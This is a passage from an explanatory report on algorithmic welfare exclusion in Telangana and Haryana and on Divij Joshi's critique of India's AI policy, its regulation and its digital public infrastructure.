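The reporters concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. But the figure is a share of the applications processed by July. It could be too high for the whole group, because families with a good case had more reason to apply and some may have become eligible only after losing their cards. It could also be too low, because many eligible families may never have heard about the process and officials may have wrongly refused others a second time, as they did Bee.

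The figure also cannot be an error rate for the software, because the count of cancellations starts in 2014, two years before Samagra Vedika existed. The News Minute reported that the Court's order covered cards cancelled under a directive from the central government in 2016, and that the state had taken 17 parameters into account. The petitioner's lawyer blamed both an algorithm and wrong Aadhaar entries. Without a reason for each cancellation, no one can separate false matches from other mistakes or from correct decisions.

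The safest conclusion is that the state itself found 15,471 applicants eligible after refusing or cancelling their cards, which is a serious failure whatever the overall rate. The reporters also visited three of the roughly ten families named in Masood's petition and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had wrongly tagged all three.

### Pensions in Haryana

Since 2020, the state of Haryana has used a database called Parivar Pehchan Patra to decide who qualifies for welfare. The database gives each family an eight-digit number. Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) describes how, six months after his pension stopped, 102-year-old Dhuli Chand led a mock wedding procession to persuade officials that he was alive.

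In August 2023 the state's chief minister said that officials had halted 63,353 old-age pensions on the basis of the database, and that 44,050 of those pensioners (69.5%) had later proved eligible. This percentage is much closer to an error rate than the Telangana figure, because its denominator is the chief minister's count of all old-age pensions halted using the database. The state had also stopped pensions for 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows over three years because it had recorded them as dead. Most of them may well have died, so these larger numbers do not measure wrongful exclusion.

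Even the 69.5% figure does not show that AI was at fault. Haryana used what it called "logic-based artificial intelligence" to estimate a family's income when neither other databases nor a home visit had settled it. The state did not tell the reporters whether the errors came from these estimates or from data-entry mistakes by clerks. Knowing the source matters for preventing further errors, even if it makes little difference to a pensioner. In one family, the database credited a nine-year-old girl with an annual income of 600,000 rupees. Her uncle or father, a bus driver, could not correct the entry without an income certificate, and officials would not issue one without the family's database record.

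### Telangana's reply

Jayesh Ranjan, then the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told the reporters that in-person checks had been "based on the discretion of officials, opaque and misused". He said they had led to corruption, while Samagra Vedika was transparent and accountable. He added that departments had tested the system on samples in several places and found "very high levels of accuracy", and that field checks had improved its accuracy further. The state had earlier said that the system attributed a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that most of these errors had been corrected.

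This defence of welfare software is serious because Indian welfare has a long history of officials diverting subsidies and claimants misrepresenting their circumstances. A local inspector with sole control over a food card can demand a bribe for it. Joshi's chapter quotes the legal scholar Upendra Baxi's description of discretion as a tool for the "individualisation of justice", but discretion also makes favouritism possible. Software that applies the same checks to everyone could exclude fewer eligible families than the inspectors did, but neither side has published an error rate for the old system, so the two cannot yet be compared.

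In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said the algorithm filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. This measures how much fraud the system catches, not how many eligible people it rejects. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 applicants are ineligible. A system that catches 95% of them will reject 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 90,000 eligible applicants, it will reject another 4,500 people who should have received food, almost a third of all its rejections.

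Ranjan also said that officials personally verified the cases of genuine applicants who were overlooked, and that the investigation had found only one such person. That is wrong, since the article describes several families and the state's own re-verification had approved thousands. Masood replied that there were thousands of exclusions and asked the state to check claims manually and tell people when it rejected them.

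An independent audit could resolve much of this dispute. Amnesty International wanted to test EntityMatch, the general product on which Posidex based Samagra Vedika, by running invented records through it, but access was too expensive. The test would have examined whether the software excluded people arbitrarily, how accurately it found duplicates and whether it discriminated against particular groups. Amnesty thanked Joshi and other independent researchers for their earlier work but did not name him as an author of its study.

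Even a completed test of EntityMatch would not have revealed the data or the threshold that Telangana used. A better audit would take a random sample of accepted and rejected households and have inspectors check them without knowing the software's result. Comparing the inspectors' findings with those of the software and of ordinary officials would show which method excluded more eligible families and which paid more ineligible ones. The state refused to give the reporters the source code, saying Posidex had "rights over" it. Amnesty objected that the Right to Information Act allows disclosure of commercial secrets if the public interest is great enough, and that officials had not considered whether it was.

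### Samagra Vedika after the investigation

Days after the investigation was published, South First reported that Telangana was using the same technology to assess applications for new food cards. By then Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident whom the state had wrongly recorded as a car owner, had won a High Court finding that she was eligible for a card, but only when the state next issued them.

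Telangana began issuing new ration cards on a large scale in 2025. Murthy (2025), in *Telangana*, reported in July that the state had received more than 2.8 million applications that year, approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391. The Siasat Daily's undated article *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes officials visiting applicants and checking their vehicles and electricity bills. Masood had asked for home visits, which could catch a mistake like the one about Bee's husband.

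The state still matches databases. According to Hyderabad News Hunt's *Telangana targets one lakh Indiramma houses with AI-driven verification*, which is also undated, officials use AI and link applicants' Aadhaar numbers to several databases before paying for construction under a housing scheme. None of these three reports names Samagra Vedika, so its exact role in 2025 and 2026 is unclear.

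## Joshi's critique of India's AI policy and digital public infrastructure

Joshi's work on welfare algorithms examined how officials used software. In *AI governance in India* (2024), a journal article published while he was a doctoral student, he asked why the government promoted it. He argued that Indian AI policy treats information about citizens as raw material for industry and relies on firms to deal with the harms, while the state keeps enough control to influence who benefits.

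### Informational capitalism

Informational capitalism is an economy in which firms profit by collecting and processing information, including data about people. A lender, for example, can use records of someone's phone payments to predict whether they will repay a loan. These firms need a constant supply of new records, so they need laws and public attitudes that let them collect them. Joshi, following earlier critics of data surveillance, says that privacy and autonomy generally suffer.

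In India, the state supplies much of what these firms need. It built Aadhaar, pays for other shared systems and decides who may use the data. Joshi traces the government's interest to the history of the country's IT industry, which grew by doing outsourced office and software work for foreign clients. As business moved to online platforms and machine learning, foreign companies took much of the profit, including from data about Indians. Policymakers responded by describing that data as a "sovereign resource" for building AI in India.

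### The policy documents

Joshi examines the assumptions in government documents about what data is for and who should regulate its use. He gives most weight to the 2018 strategy by the government think tank NITI Aayog, because it influenced much of what followed. NITI Aayog wanted AI to improve healthcare, education and infrastructure, which the Indian state has traditionally dominated. But it described the state as a facilitator of private companies, warned that public spending could discourage private investment, and presented India's population as a test bed for new products.

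Other official bodies then worked out how to make the data available.

| Year | Document | What Joshi takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Expert report on data protection | Keep personal data in India, where the government could claim it for domestic AI |
| 2019 | Draft E-Commerce Policy | Data is the "oil" of the information economy |
| 2019 | Personal Data Protection Bill | Let the government acquire non-personal data to target services and plan policy |
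| 2020 | AI Stack paper | Build shared databases, computing systems and technical connections for AI developers |
| 2020 | Proposed framework for non-personal data | Let firms trade such data in an open market |
| 2022 | Draft National Data Governance Framework Policy | Open government datasets to researchers and start-ups |

Most of these were proposals, and the government withdrew the 2019 bill. They are good evidence of what officials wanted, but not of the amount of data that firms obtained. Joshi thinks the same ideas shaped the 2023 data protection law and that the law substantially weakened people's rights over their data.

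### Self-regulation, contractors and state control

Officials acknowledged that AI could discriminate or invade privacy. In its later papers on "responsible AI", NITI Aayog mostly recommended ethical principles and self-regulation, as did four expert committees set up by the IT ministry. Joshi objects that NITI Aayog treated the dangers as remote, although public bodies were already using AI systems in welfare and policing. An ethical code also gives someone who loses a benefit no legal way to get it back.

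Joshi also argues that translating a policy into data and instructions for software involves policy decisions. To deny food cards to car owners, for instance, a programmer needs to know which database proves ownership and how closely two names must match. A government that hires a contractor, as Telangana did for Samagra Vedika, may buy these decisions as part of a technical service. Procurement rules check whether an agency spent its money properly, but they do not give the public a say in how the system should treat doubtful cases.

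Joshi relies here on general research about outsourcing and does not follow any single contract from tender to use. So he shows how contractors could gain power over policy, but not how often they have. In some projects, officials may have made the important choices themselves and asked the company only to carry them out.

Joshi does not think the result is simply a free market, because India's political and constitutional commitments to welfare require some central planning. The state also decides which databases companies can use and which technical standards prevail, and it could use those powers to favour Indian companies over foreign ones. A government can therefore leave harms largely unregulated and still direct the industry in other ways.

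### The case for light regulation

The best-developed reply is Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India. They interviewed 17 anonymous officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and found broad agreement, including among most of civil society, that India did not yet need a comprehensive AI law.

Their case rests partly on existing law. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do may already breach consumer law, and someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face criminal charges. Disability law can apply to discriminatory hiring software. Nobody had assessed the remaining risks thoroughly enough to know what new rules should cover.

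They also thought premature rules would be expensive and badly enforced. India's regulators were short of technical expertise, and businesses were already preparing for a new data protection law. A developing country also loses benefits if its hospitals and farms adopt useful tools late. The government expected AI to add nearly $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. By comparison, the European Commission estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion, which Mohanty and Sahu acknowledge is a small fraction of Europe's economy.

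They recommended self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months but did not rule out new legal rights, such as a right to object to automated decisions and a right to compensation when someone misuses AI. Not all of their interviewees trusted voluntary commitments. One described a hospital that collects health data for a diagnosis and later uses it to train AI without the patient's knowledge. An activist said the government's own use of AI needed immediate intervention.

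Joshi says that large technology companies have often promoted ethical codes over regulation. The industry positions described in the Carnegie study are more mixed. None of the industry representatives interviewed wanted a standalone AI law, but Microsoft had called for laws covering the most capable models, and its president, Brad Smith, had said that no industry "has successfully regulated itself entirely".

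The case for waiting to regulate AI is less persuasive for welfare than for a start-up selling a writing assistant, whose customers can leave. Mohanty and Sahu wanted the government to tie each new rule to a specific market failure, but a family that loses its food card cannot switch to another supplier. They also wanted evidence of harm first, which is hard to gather when agencies don't have to disclose their systems.

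Joshi's view of existing law is closer to Mohanty and Sahu's than it looks. In "Automated Administration", he argued that old legal principles already applied to new software. But the areas of law that Mohanty and Sahu list as relevant to AI, from privacy to contract, do not include administrative law. Applying existing law to AI would protect welfare claimants much better if it included the principles of administrative law.

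### Indian policy since 2024

The IT ministry released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. The ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, stressed that the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025). The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists seven principles, including fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint". The drafting committee concluded that current laws could deal with many of the risks and that Parliament could fill gaps with targeted amendments.

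Later policy largely supports Joshi's claim that the government would keep making data available to AI developers. By February 2026, its AIKosh platform held more than 9,500 datasets and 273 AI models, and the committee wanted more sharing. *DPI*, an article by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, describes a December 2025 government white paper that called for treating AI infrastructure as "a shared national resource". However, the number of datasets does not show how many contain information about people, and few of the concerns in Joshi's article apply to data such as weather records and pictures of crops.

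His point about state control has held up even better. The government offers more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI, at subsidised prices, and aims to reach 100,000. It now has a say in who gets an expensive resource that every AI developer needs. Joshi expected this kind of policy to serve private firms, perhaps domestic ones above all. The government says it wants to stop AI from being concentrated in a few companies or places. A list of who received the computing time, and how much, would help show which account is right.

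The committee favoured self-regulation through voluntary measures but admitted that these lack legal force and that users often have no effective way to complain. It recommended compulsory complaint procedures, human oversight in sensitive sectors and a national database of AI incidents. New laws appear only in the long-term part of its action plan.

The government has moved faster on online content, with binding rules on AI-generated material in 2026. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before releasing certain AI models, then withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism. That episode, which Joshi does not discuss, suggests that the government is more willing to restrain AI companies than the policy documents imply. It has been slower to accept similar duties for its own use of AI.

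The committee proposed training officials to make better-informed decisions when buying AI systems. Trained officials would notice more of the choices hidden in a contractor's design, but training alone would not require them to publish those choices or consult the people affected.

### Digital public infrastructure

The committee also wanted to combine AI with digital public infrastructure (DPI), the subject of Joshi's doctoral research. DPI means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, built or coordinated by the state. Each component is meant to be built once so that other services can connect to it. For example, a bank can check a new customer's identity through Aadhaar and move money through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system, without building either. The concept gained international attention during India's G20 presidency in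 2023, but *Digital Public Infrastructure* (Deshmukh and Diepeveen, 2025) describes both its definition and its achievements as uncertain.

Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025) traces how Aadhaar changed from a welfare tool into a commercial one. The government launched it in 2009, promising to reduce corruption in public services. A 2013 redesign let outside companies use it to identify customers, first banks and then mobile phone companies. A 2016 law opened it to many more businesses. The Supreme Court struck down commercial use in 2018, but later amendments restored much of it, and in January 2025 the government extended it to private services that promote "ease of living".

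UPI, launched in 2016, now handles more than 650 million transactions a day. A non-profit company owned by the central bank and a group of commercial banks runs it, and Phenomenal World notes that India's right-to-information law does not cover that company. Citizens therefore cannot use the law to ask how UPI works, even though the system serves a public purpose.

### The thesis and the post at ODI Global

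Joshi's thesis does not appear to be publicly available yet, so what it covers is known only from his biographies, which give his research questions but not his findings. According to POINT, he studied how "platformisation" and "datafication" are changing government and informational capitalism in India. Platformisation means reorganising a service around a digital system that other organisations plug into, and datafication means turning people's activities into records that computers can analyse. An earlier biography, in Computer Says Maybe's *Technology Nationalism in India w/ Divij Joshi*, mentions DPI by name and adds that he was studying how it affects ideas of economic development and "political subjectivity", roughly how people come to see themselves as citizens.

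That biography accompanied a 50-minute podcast interview in April 2025, when Joshi was already a Research Fellow at ODI Global. The episode description, written by the producers and not attributable to Joshi, accuses the Indian government of using technology to disguise authoritarianism. At ODI he works on the political economy and global politics of digital technologies, but ODI does not seem to have published anything under his name.

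### Lower costs and wider access

*The case for expanding digital public infrastructure* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, presents DPI as an affordable way for countries to modernise public services. Governments in advanced economies spend about $250 per person a year on digital projects, compared with $14 elsewhere, and closing the gap would cost nearly $1.4 trillion a year. Reusing open, shared systems is cheaper than having each department buy its own and depend on one supplier.

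Lower costs can also let businesses serve people they used to ignore. Chatham House reports that Aadhaar cut the cost of checking a customer's identity from $10–12 to about $0.20. A bank that spends $10 on the check will probably lose money on a customer who saves a few dollars a month. At $0.20, the account may be worth opening. More than twice as many adults in India had a bank account in 2021 as in 2011. In Brazil, the central bank's Pix payment system charges merchants an average of 0.22%, a tenth of the usual credit card fee. Such systems also give local businesses tools to compete with richer foreign companies.

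Some of the numbers are less well supported than the general argument. Phenomenal World cites a widely circulated estimate that Aadhaar cut a bank's cost of taking on a customer from $0.12 to $0.06, but notes that the calculation has no source. A starting cost of 12 cents is so far from $10 that the size of the saving remains unclear. Accounts may also go unused after they are opened. *Building digital public infrastructure for cities and communities*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives an estimate that India's systems produced $31.8 billion of economic value in 2022, about 0.9% of GDP. That total does not show how much went to poor households and how much to companies.

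Average savings don't measure exclusion, either. Phenomenal World cites research finding that more than 1.5 million people in one Indian state lost access to food rations at some point during Aadhaar's introduction. An identity check that saves a bank money can still be disastrous for someone whose fingerprints fail to match. Chatham House accepts that these technologies may threaten privacy and civil liberties, but believes that transparency, democratic oversight and strong legal safeguards can address the problem. Joshi has spent much of his career showing how often Indian systems operated without these protections.

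### Sovereignty and the missing prescription

Joshi discussed dependence on foreign firms at the POINT conference in June 2026, in a debate about the power of large technology companies with Soizic Penicaud, a co-founder of the French Observatory of Public Sector Algorithms. POINT Conference's *When Big Tech Becomes the State* (2026) reports his argument that many public institutions lack the capacity to manage rapid technological change and depend on companies with more expertise and money. He said a country without strong local systems would be "eaten up by big tech".

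Joshi shares one aim with supporters of DPI, but he rejects the idea that local companies are good and foreign ones bad. To him, sovereignty means that communities and institutions can make decisions democratically, based on local needs and research. An Indian company that runs a secret welfare algorithm would fail that test just as an American one would. "You cannot simply nationalize companies like Google," he said, calling instead for local accountability systems to protect citizens' rights.

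This goes a little further than *AI governance in India*, which he described as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive". He ended that article by calling for more democratic participation in technology policy and for changes to administrative, constitutional, data protection and competition law, but he did not specify the changes. A scholar can reasonably identify a problem without solving it, but a minister would need to know whether the state should write its own welfare software, which would remove the contractor but might leave the same officials making the same choices in private. Joshi also does not estimate how much his preferred safeguards would cost or how much they would slow useful services.

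The gap matters more for DPI. A government with $14 a head to spend may not be able to build a separate system for each department, and buying them from foreign companies would increase the dependence Joshi warns about. A shared public system may be its only affordable option. Joshi's public statements do not specify which parts of Aadhaar or UPI such a government should copy, which businesses it should allow to connect, or who should be able to disconnect them.
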